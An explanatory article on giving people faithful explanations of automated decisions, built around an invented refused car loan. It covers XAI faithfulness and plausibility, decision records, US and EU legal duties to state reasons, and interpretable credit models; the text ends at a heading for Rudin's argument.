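# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: methods and faithfulness

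## What it means to explain a decision by default, and faithfully

An explanation of an automated decision describes, for the person affected, what led a computer system to its output. Lenders use such systems to refuse credit, carmakers to steer and brake cars, factories to direct robots, and delivery platforms to suspend couriers' accounts. An explanation is given by default when the affected person receives it with the decision, without having to ask. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents what made the system produce that particular output. Research on both is called explainable AI, or XAI. Several laws now require reasons of some kind.

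### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for $12,000 to buy a car. The case and its numbers are invented, but the steps are typical. The lender cannot observe whether she will repay, so it collects facts that tend to go with repayment, called features. Her income is $52,000 a year, her credit history goes back six years, she missed one payment two years ago, and her credit utilization, the share of her available credit that she is using, is 85%. A model, here a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers, uses these features to compute a score, which is the estimated probability that she will repay. Her score is 0.87, and the lender refuses her because it approves only applicants who score above its threshold of 0.90.

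Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write these steps as a rule. The lender approves when p̂(x̃) > τ and otherwise refuses, where x̃ stands for the features in the lender's files, p̂ for the model and τ for the threshold. The hat on p̂ indicates that the model only estimates the true probability of repayment, and the tilde on x̃ indicates that the files may not match the facts. The lender chooses the threshold based on how much risk to accept, but wherever it is set, some people who would have repaid will fall below it.

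In this case the files are wrong. The applicant owes $3,400 on a card with a limit of $10,000, but the credit bureau lists the limit as $4,000. At her true utilization of 34%, the model would have given her a score of 0.93 and the lender would have approved the loan. She knows none of this, and what she finds out depends on what the lender writes to her.

### True, convincing and useful

The lender could write that her credit utilization was too high. That is true for this model and this applicant, because the model would have approved her if the figure had been lower. She would look up the figure, find that the credit limit was wrong, and ask the bureau to correct it.

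The lender could instead write that her income was too low for the amount she requested. She would probably believe it, since lenders do refuse people for that reason. But suppose this model stops responding to income above about $45,000, so that even a raise to $70,000 would leave her score at 0.87. The stated reason would then be false, even if nobody lied. A clerk may have ticked the closest entry on a standard form. She would look for a better-paid job instead of getting the wrong limit in her file corrected.

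Or the lender could write that she did not reach the minimum score. That would be correct, but she could do nothing with it. Regulation B, the US rule on notices of credit refusal, treats such a reason as insufficient. A lender can also fail her by sending too much information. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that merely communicating the algorithm would not have been an intelligible explanation.

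The standard terms for these differences come from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The letter about income is plausible but unfaithful. They suggest that this may be the worst combination when a decision has legal consequences, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual grounds. Language models make this combination easy to produce. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

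Usefulness is another separate property, and it concerns what the reader can do with the explanation, such as correct an error, dispute the decision or apply again with a better chance. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights the words in a text on which a model supposedly based its answer. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the content-word highlights more because they look better, so they rely on the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A trial in which people decide better with explanations is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right is no evidence either, because anyone who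 understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps its reader predict what the model would do with slightly different inputs, as a faithful one should. If the lender names utilization, the applicant will correctly predict that a lower figure raises her score, but if the lender names income, she will wrongly predict that a raise helps. Researchers have built several measures on similar ideas, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

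Faithfulness comes in degrees, whatever the measure. A letter that names only utilization leaves out the missed payment, which may also have counted slightly against the applicant. Every explanation short enough to read omits something. That is why Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use, and for which inputs, rather than reject a whole method over one counterexample.

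### Neither a manual nor a defence

XAI researchers call a description of a whole model global and an explanation of one decision local. The most important factor can differ between the two, so a lender that publishes only a global description may not have told an applicant why she was refused. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit model that puts half its weight on income across all applicants, while credit history decides one particular case. An honest employee could also produce the false letter about income by looking up which feature matters most in general and giving it as the reason for this refusal. The same problem arises in systems that chain several AI steps together. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that design documents for such a system provide a general diagram of the pipeline but no record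 of how its parts worked together on one occasion.

An explanation also differs from a justification. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification gives the grounds on which the decision is right and just. A lender can owe an explanation even when the justification is hard to see. Under *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that oversees consumer lending, if the age of an applicant's car was an actual reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to her creditworthiness.

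Górski thinks that consumers need the justification more. He argues that nobody expects a judge to hand over the pattern of neurons that fired during deliberation, and that a table of model weights would help a loan applicant about as little. In his view, she should get the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. He is right about the table of weights, but someone can write a good justification without looking at the model. Shanklin and colleagues point out that US law requires lenders to give reasons partly to discourage discrimination, and that a lender free to give any respectable reason could name a harmless one when the real basis was a protected characteristic, such as race. A justification protects the applicant only if it starts from the factors that the model actually used.

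### What "by default" demands

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the Federal Reserve Board (2011) set out, a US lender that refuses credit can either state its reasons "as a matter of course" or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it takes the second option, she has sixty days to ask and the lender has thirty days to answer. Only the first option is explanation by default, because the applicant gets the reasons without asking.

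An applicant who is told only that she may ask for an explanation doesn't learn that her file contains a wrong card limit, so she has little reason to ask. Asking can also be slow. The Austrian phone customer had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), but failed the credit check. Her attempt to find out why took her to the data protection authority and then through several stages up to the EU's highest court.

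Explaining decisions by default shifts the work to the organisation that makes them. The organisation has to give reasons for every refusal, including the many that nobody would have queried, and at that volume it cannot have an analyst study each case. It must also settle which outputs count as decisions. This is fairly easy for a lender, but a self-driving car makes many small steering corrections on every trip, and no passenger wants all of them explained.

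The organisation also has to record its reasons when it makes the decision. Lenders retrain their models, so if the applicant asks for reasons on day sixty and the lender runs her file through a newer version, it will get reasons for a decision it never made. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on language models, similarly notes that an auditor who replays a decision may get a different result and be unable to tell whether random sampling, a new model version or a changed input caused the difference. Brandes (2026) also observes, in *Record Sufficiency*, that a reader cannot tell a record written afterwards, even an accurate one, from a rationalisation.

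What the organisation needs, then, is a decision record: a stored entry for each decision, made as the system decides, from which someone can later reconstruct it. The record in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) holds an identifier for the input, the model and its version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final label. For the refused loan, a record that also supports the lender's letter might look like this:

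| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Application and time | No. 20417, 3 March, 10:42 |
| Features as the model received them | Income $52,000; history 6 years; missed payments 1; utilization 85% |
| Source of the utilization figure | Credit bureau report, 2 March |
| Model version | 14 |
| Score and threshold | 0.87 against 0.90 |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Reason sent to applicant | Credit utilization |

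The recorded features must be the values that went into the model, including any errors. If the bureau corrects the card limit in April and the lender's system overwrites the old figure, the file will show an applicant with 34% utilization and a refusal that makes no sense. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for a similar reason that organisations must record what actually happens, since daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure. They also warn that storing everything endangers privacy and gives reviewers too much material to work through.

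With the same model and inputs, a lender can often replay the recorded decision and get 0.87 again, but *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that data good enough for a replay may not be enough to judge whether the system had the right information in the first place. A well-formed record can also be false. Brandes planted single defects in 164 variants of three made-up records and ran them through a standard format check, which rejected all the variants that lacked a required field and no others. A false record also passed all four of the checks that Brandes defined. The record alone can't establish whether utilization drove the refusal, so someone has to test that separately, for instance by running version 14 again with a different utilization figure.

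### Two ways to get the reasons

Inherently interpretable models are simple enough that a person can read the reasons for a decision from the calculation itself. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree for loans, a series of questions about income, employment and credit history in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The lender can trace an applicant's path and tell her which answer turned it towards refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg see the appeal of such models but want evidence for each one claimed to be interpretable. Researchers once regarded attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that weight some words of a text above others, as interpretable in this sense, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

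For models too complex to interpret directly, developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the model has produced its output. A common approach is to change the inputs, measure how the score changes, and summarise the results as a number for each feature or as a simpler model that behaves similarly near the case being explained. This lets a lender use any model and still get reasons for its decisions. But the summary is an approximation, and Douglas concludes from this that a right to explanation is feasible only where the model is interpretable. That conclusion is too strong if faithfulness comes in degrees, because a rough summary may still correctly identify the one feature that led to a rejection, and a lender can check whether it did. His concern does apply to lenders that send out such summaries without checking them.

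### Weeks, seconds and a moving arm

A US lender has thirty days from receiving a complete loan application to notify the applicant, which is enough time to compute the reasons carefully and test them before it writes. The applicant also has time to read the letter twice, compare it with her credit file and take advice. The CFPB's commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

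A passenger whose self-driving car brakes hard has only a few seconds to take in an explanation and no record to check it against. According to the survey of earlier research in *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, people understand a car better and trust it more when they hear why it acts than when they hear only what it is doing. Their ratings also depend on the timing, the perceived risk and whether the explanation is correct. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) cautions that explanations that may build trust can also contain errors. A passenger who hears "pedestrian ahead" after the car has braked for a shadow will usually have no way of finding out that the explanation is wrong.

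Like the passenger, a worker beside an industrial robot has little time, but the worker is also within reach of the machine. When the arm stops, the worker needs to know before it moves again whether it has detected a person, finished its task or developed a fault, because that determines whether it is safe to step in. The worker may see the same kind of stop a hundred times in a shift and will soon ignore messages that add nothing. A false reason can injure someone, for example if the display shows "waiting for part" when the real cause is a failing sensor, and the worker reaches in with the part.

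## Laws that require reasons, automatically or on request

Legislators have given a right to reasons mainly to people like the loan applicant and the suspended courier, and much less to the passenger or the worker beside the robot. The duties to explain are spread across separate laws on credit, platform work, data protection and AI, so a lender in Ohio and a delivery company in Lyon must give different explanations at different times. Only some of these laws expressly require the explanation to match what the system did.

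| Law | Decisions covered | Who owes the reasons | When | Must they match the system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusing credit or worsening its terms | The lender | Within 30 days of a complete application, or 30 days after a request | Yes, expressly |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Suspending an account, refusing pay and similar decisions that an automated system takes or supports | The platform | By the day the decision takes effect | Only by implication |
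| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | The organisation responsible for the data | Within one month of a request | Yes, as the EU's highest court reads it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | The organisation using the system | On request, with no fixed deadline | Only by implication |

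### Thirty days to explain a refused loan

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating. It requires lenders to give reasons for every adverse action, which includes refusing credit, closing an account or making its terms worse. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the details, which apply whether a loan officer or a machine-learning model made the decision.

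The thirty days begin once the lender has all the information it normally considers. Within that time, it must send a written notice with its name and address and those of the federal agency that oversees it. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that the notice must also include either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them. The CFPB publishes sample forms for both options. Four include the reasons, while Form C-5 tells the applicant only that she may ask for them. A lender that sends Form C-5 has complied even if the applicant never asks and so never learns why she was turned down.

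Under the CFPB's official commentary, any reasons the lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. This is in effect a legal requirement of faithfulness, and it is more explicit than any in the three European laws. In the invented case of the $12,000 car loan, the letter that gave the applicant's income as the reason would not meet this requirement, whatever the clerk who ticked the box intended.

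Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons must then come from the stage that the application failed. If the application passes the model but a loan officer turns it down, the lender must name the factors that the officer reviewed, even if the model also used them. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. Some systems also have knock-out rules, such as automatic refusal of anyone who has declared bankruptcy, and a lender that applies one must disclose that specific factor. These requirements limit the use of explanation methods that examine only the model, because such a method would give a precise but irrelevant answer about an applicant whom a knock-out rule had already excluded.

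Missing paperwork is no excuse either. A lender that had enough data to decide, and did decide, cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason.

The requirements are loose in other ways. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The car lender could write just "credit utilization" and leave out the 85% and the credit limit the bureau used to calculate it, in which case the applicant could not tell from the letter that the figure was wrong. The commentary also does not prescribe a single method for choosing the principal reasons, so two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could lawfully name different ones.

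A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, fills part of this gap. A lender that relied on outside information, such as a credit report, must say so. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. With both disclosures, the car buyer would at least know to check her utilization at the bureau. But the lender cannot send the key factors in place of its own reasons, because they explain the score it bought, and its decision may have depended on something else, such as her income or the size of the loan.

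A dealer who passes a lender's reasons to the applicant can also omit or misstate them. Car dealers often send one application to several lenders, and Regulation B allows a single notice to cover all of them if it shows which reasons belong to which lender. A lender is not liable for the dealer misstating its information if it gave the dealer that information accurately and promptly and keeps reasonable procedures.

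### The bureau withdraws its guidance on algorithms

The CFPB used to say more about machine learning. Its circulars explain to other enforcement agencies how it reads the law, and two of them dealt with adverse action notices. In Circular 2022-03, the bureau took the position that a lender cannot use the excuse that its model is too complicated to explain. Circular 2023-03, published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), covered the sample forms, which include a checklist of common reasons. In the passage Compliance Alliance reproduces, the bureau wrote that lenders must disclose the factors they used even when these may surprise the applicant, for instance because the data would not normally appear in a credit file. Overly broad or vague reasons did not comply.

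On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. Section 1002.9 and the commentary on accuracy are still in place, and neither exempts complex models. But applicants have lost a text to cite. If a lender's model rejects an applicant because of, say, her shopping history, and the lender ticks the nearest entry on the checklist, she now has to argue from the rule's general wording that this is not good enough.

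The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, in a final rule of 22 April 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, lists adverse action notices and record retention among the parts that the rule left unchanged. The main change was to remove the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. Since the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, a discrimination claim under Regulation B has required proof of intent. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down.

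The notice duty remains unchanged, but it probably matters more now. An applicant who has to show what a lender intended has few documents to start from, and the lender's stated reasons are one of them.

### Written reasons for a suspended courier

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on algorithms protect couriers and drivers whether or not they count as employees.

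Article 11 gives workers the right to an oral or written explanation, on request, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. For the most serious decisions, the platform must send a written statement of reasons without being asked, no later than the day the decision takes effect. These are decisions to restrict, suspend or close an account, refuse to pay for completed work or change a worker's contractual status, and any others with similar effects. This is stricter than the US rule, which allows thirty days and accepts a notice of the right to ask for reasons in place of the reasons themselves.

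The words "or supported" also cover decisions that a person made with a computer's help. This is necessary because Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Human involvement makes it harder to say what a faithful statement of reasons would contain. Suppose a faulty GPS signal makes a courier's location jump three times in one evening. A fraud model flags him because of the jumps, and an employee reads the alert and confirms the suspension within twenty seconds. Formally, the reasons are the employee's. The employee might write "suspected fraud", which is true but gives the courier nothing to answer because it doesn't mention the location jumps.

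The directive requires clear and plain language and entitles the worker to discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision" with a contact person, but it has no counterpart to the American wording about factors actually scored. A courier can argue from "having led to" that the platform must disclose what triggered the alert and may not substitute a rationale composed afterwards. That is the more natural reading, but he has to infer it, whereas a US borrower can quote the rule.

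The worker can also check the letter against the information that Article 9 requires the platform to give workers no later than their first working day: the main parameters its decision systems take into account, their relative importance, and the grounds on which it closes accounts. This global description cannot explain one suspension, but it can reveal a bad explanation if the letter relies on a ground that the platform never listed.

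A worker who disputes the decision can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks from the request to send a written reply that is "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where correction is impossible, pay compensation. The platform also has two weeks to make the correction but, on a literal reading, they run from the day it adopted the decision. If a courier asks for a review on day ten, the platform may reply as late as day twenty-four, ten days after the correction was due.

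Data protection authorities enforce these articles where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. National courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. Article 11 does not protect workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, a category that may include some self-employed people who sell services to consumers.

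A directive binds governments, which have to transpose it (write its rules into national law). Until they do, a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026. *EU Platform Work Directive*, Parekh and Bell's survey of colleagues across Europe at the employment law firm Littler, reported during 2026 that transposition was still at an early stage and that several countries had not published a draft bill. Spain and Belgium already had laws on platform work, though, and Spain's duty of algorithmic transparency extends to any employer that uses algorithms or AI in employment decisions. In a country that has missed the deadline, a suspended courier has to rely on the GDPR, under which he must ask for the reasons.

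### What a GDPR request obtains

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to find out what data an organisation holds about them and to receive a copy. Paragraph 1(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a system makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The controller, the organisation that decides how and why the data are used, must answer within a month and may take two more if the request is complex. For years lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

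The case of the Austrian customer and the €10 phone contract settled much of that argument. Her claim was against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed her credit standing for the phone operator. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving it relies heavily on it. That ruling matters to applicants because the business that turns them down may know little about how the bureau arrived at the score.

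An Austrian court had already ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had breached the GDPR by not supplying meaningful information about the logic or, at least, not adequately explaining why it could not. The customer then asked another court to enforce that decision, but the second court did not know exactly what the company had to hand over. It referred the question to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

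According to the CJEU, the controller has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to see which of her data it used and how. The words "actually applied" impose the same requirement as "actually considered or scored" in the American commentary, so a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the court suggested but did not require.

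If the car buyer had applied to a fully automated lender in Vienna, a good answer to her request would state that the model had used a utilization of 85% and would have approved the loan at 34%. The copy of her data would let her trace the 85% to the wrong card limit. She would learn much more than she would from an American notice reading "credit utilization", but only if she asked, and she might have to wait a month or longer. The ruling also does not settle how closely a simplified explanation must match the model. A controller that computes its reasons with an approximate method therefore cannot be sure that a court would accept them as a description of what it "actually applied".

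Companies that receive such requests often reply that the logic is a trade secret. The court left that defence available, but the company does not decide whether it succeeds. A controller that believes the answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the applicant may see. A national law may not contain a blanket rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The authority or court can also compare the protected material with the explanation the company was willing to give, which an applicant with only a letter cannot do. This happens only if a dispute gets that far, and few people will pursue one over a €10 contract.

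Because the duty to explain applies only to fully automated decisions, companies can also try to avoid it by saying that an employee approved the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this defense on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by mostly British drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud, and said that staff had reviewed the cases. For several of the drivers, the court found that the human review had been little more than symbolic, so it treated their deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. Ola had to disclose how it used automated profiles of its drivers, including a score for the probability of fraud. Both companies pleaded trade secrecy, but the court held that this did not outweigh the drivers' interest in understanding decisions that affected their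 livelihood.

After these rulings, a company cannot avoid Article 15(1)(h) by having someone click "confirm", but it still can by employing a reviewer who has the time and authority to disagree with the software. The affected person may then get a better decision but have a weaker right to an explanation of it. The Platform Work Directive closes that gap for platform workers. The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

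### Has Article 86 begun to apply?

The EU's AI Act closes the same gap for a wider group of people, at least on paper. Article 86 covers decisions that a "deployer", the organisation using an AI system, takes on the basis of the system's output. This includes decisions by a loan officer who uses a score on her screen. The system must be high-risk and fall under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, creditworthiness, education and border control. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, although it is also on the list. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

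She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. This explanation differs from the US notice. A bank might comply by writing that an AI system produced a risk score, that the officer gave the score great weight, and that the applicant's existing debts were the main concern. It is less clear that the bank would have to say which features produced the score. Article 86 sets no deadline and does not expressly require accuracy, although an explanation that misdescribed the system's role could hardly be meaningful.

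The right also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it, as The Art of Service notes in its summary. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, predicted in a commentary that Article 86 would be overshadowed by the GDPR right and have limited practical effect. That seems correct for fully automated decisions. But for the many decisions in which a person makes real use of a score, the GDPR gives no right to the logic, and Article 86 would be the main EU law an applicant could rely on.

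It is hard to say whether she can use it yet. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry, gave the starting date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. A few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed much of the law on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

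The omnibus did this by amending Article 113, which sets the Act's dates. Under the amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act still applies from 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. One exception delays sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems and the obligations of those who make and use them, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, section 4 ("Remedies"), according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, and none of the exceptions mentions that section. The omnibus amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so the wording of Article 86 is unchanged. Going by Article 113 alone, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026.

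Article 86 refers to a "high-risk AI system", but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, section 1. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that these rules are among the postponed parts. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which lists credit scoring. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the postponed section also exempts some of the listed systems, and nobody can be certain which ones until it applies.

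Article 111(2) is the greater obstacle. It covers high-risk systems that were placed on the market or put into use before the date on which the high-risk chapter applies. "This Regulation" applies to the organisations that make or use those systems only if the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. For Annex III systems the date is now 2 December 2027, so every system in use today predates it. Read literally, Article 111(2) suspends the whole Act for those systems, including Article 86, except for the rules on prohibited practices. The Article 86 right would then take effect in August 2026 but apply to no system for another sixteen months.

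The literal reading, under which the grace period applies to the bank too, fits the text better. Article 111(2) refers to operators, a term that in the AI Act includes deployers, and it covers the regulation as a whole. A court could still conclude that the grace period concerns only the duties of making and marketing a product, not an individual's right against the bank that refused her. The omnibus's preamble presents the grace period as a way of giving enough time to providers, the companies that develop such systems, and it discusses product units, certification and conformity assessment. Until a court decides otherwise, an applicant who wants an explanation from a private company in the EU is safer basing her request on the GDPR where she can, and citing Article 86 only in addition.

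Even after December 2027, the right may apply to some systems and not others. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, while a competitor that installs a new one would have to explain its decisions from the first day. Much will depend on what counts as a significant change, which the regulation does not define, as the law firm COBALT points out. Lenders regularly retrain their models, and it is uncertain whether fitting the same kind of model to newer data changes its "design". Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the system has changed.

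None of these dates makes a difference for the passenger or the factory worker, because Article 86 is limited to Annex III, and AI that serves as a safety component in vehicles and machines falls under Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws. Under the omnibus, only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to industrial machinery, and the substantive requirements for AI in machines are to come through the EU's Machinery Regulation, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

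## Models simple enough to supply their own reasons

The oldest inherently interpretable model in common use is the points scorecard, a table that assigns points to each range of each feature. A lender adds up an applicant's points and approves the loan if the total reaches a pass mark. A clerk could do this on paper, and the reasons for the decision can be read directly from the points that determined it.

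### Sixty points short

Suppose a lender's scorecard covers four features and has a pass mark of 145. An applicant scores 90, so the lender refuses her. To turn her points into reasons, the lender needs a reference case to compare them with. Here the reference is the average of applicants who scored just above the pass mark.

| Feature | Her points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
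| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit utilization | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Delinquencies (late payments) | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 150 | 60 |

The reasons, in order of shortfall, are utilization, credit history, delinquencies and inquiries. The shortfalls add up to 60, the whole gap between her total and the reference group's average, because each total is a plain sum. Ranking the reasons by her points alone would have given a different order, because she scored lower on inquiries than on delinquencies. Her shortfall was larger on delinquencies because the reference applicants did much better there.

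The order also depends on the reference. If the lender compared her with all its applicants, and they averaged 32, 38, 38 and 28 points, her shortfalls would be 17, 18, 8 and 3, and credit history would overtake utilization. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, note that the official commentary on Regulation B describes both comparisons. They show a similar reversal in a simulation with a more complex model, for an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53%. Delinquency was her biggest disadvantage against a broad sample of narrowly approved applicants, but utilization was her biggest disadvantage against approved applicants with payment histories closer to hers, whose utilization averaged 27%. A lender should therefore choose its reference in advance and store it in the decision record. Otherwise,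 it could pick whichever comparison gives the most convenient reason.

Developers derive the points from data on past borrowers. They divide each feature into ranges and calculate a weight of evidence for each range, which measures how common that range is among people who defaulted relative to people who repaid. If 24% of defaulters and 8% of other borrowers had a utilization above 80%, the weight is ln(24/8), or about 1.10. Developers then use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to fit a coefficient for each feature that takes the other features into account. They multiply the weights by the coefficients and rescale the results into points, with fewer points for riskier ranges.

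### From points to curves

Generalized additive models extend this idea, and *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) points out how closely they match the scorecards used in credit. Their general form is:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a loan, y is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of repayment, p. The constant b is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, a curve that converts the value of one feature into a contribution. The link function g is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a sum of contributions can be any number while a probability must be between 0 and 1. In a scorecard, every shape function is a step function.

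In the invented $12,000 car loan example, the applicant's score of 0.87 corresponds to log odds of 1.90, and the threshold of 0.90 to 2.20, so she fell short by 0.30. At her true utilization of 34%, she would have scored 0.93, or log odds of 2.59. If the lender's model is additive, the wrong card limit lowered her log odds by 0.69, more than twice her shortfall. The income curve would be flat above $45,000, so anyone who looked at the plot could see that a letter giving her income as the reason was false.

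The classic way to train an additive model is to fit splines, which are smooth curves made of pieces joined at points called knots. The computer looks for the curves that best fit the past records, with a penalty for sharp bends so that they don't follow every random variation in the data.

Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves from decision trees instead. Ordinary boosting fits hundreds or thousands of small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A single tree can mix several features, which is why nobody can read the result. EBM training cycles through the features and allows each tree to use only one of them. The computer then adds up all the trees for utilization to get a single curve. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), this gives exact explanations of individual predictions,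 because the contributions the lender reads off are the same numbers the model added up.

Separate curves cannot capture how one feature's effect depends on another. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of 85% utilization, which has the same weight of evidence on a scorecard whether the file is fifteen years old with no late payments or two years old with several recent ones. EBMs can therefore include terms for selected pairs of features, such as f(utilization, credit history), which developers plot as a heat map. These terms improve accuracy but complicate the reasons. If a pair lowers an applicant's score by 0.3, the lender must either name the combination or divide the 0.3 between the two features. The formula does not determine that division, so the lender needs a separate rule, such as Shapley values, a general method for dividing a total among the factors that contributed to it.

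Developers can also impose monotonicity constraints, which force a curve to go only up or only down. Without one, the income curve might dip between $60,000 and $65,000 because a few borrowers in that range happened to default, and the lender could tell an applicant that her income was too high. With the constraint, a higher income can never lower her score, as long as the constraint also covers any pair terms that include income. But a constraint may also hide a real pattern. If people who never use their cards default more often than light users, a utilization curve that can only fall cannot show this.

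### Short rule lists and sparse trees

Another approach keeps the number of steps small. A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the system checks in order: if the applicant went bankrupt in the last two years, refuse; otherwise, if her utilization is above 80% and her history is shorter than three years, refuse; otherwise, approve. A sparse decision tree is a branching version with few endpoints. Training typically searches for the rules or branches that minimize errors plus a fixed penalty for each one added.

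In a rule-based model, the reason for a refusal is the rule that applied, which is easy to state. Decision trees need a little more care. An applicant's path may run through "income above $40,000" and then "utilization above 80%" before ending in a refusal. Her income may have counted in her favour, so the lender has to check which different answer would have led to approval. Hard cut-offs are another drawback, since 79% and 81% utilization can lead to opposite decisions.

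### Rudin's argument against black boxes

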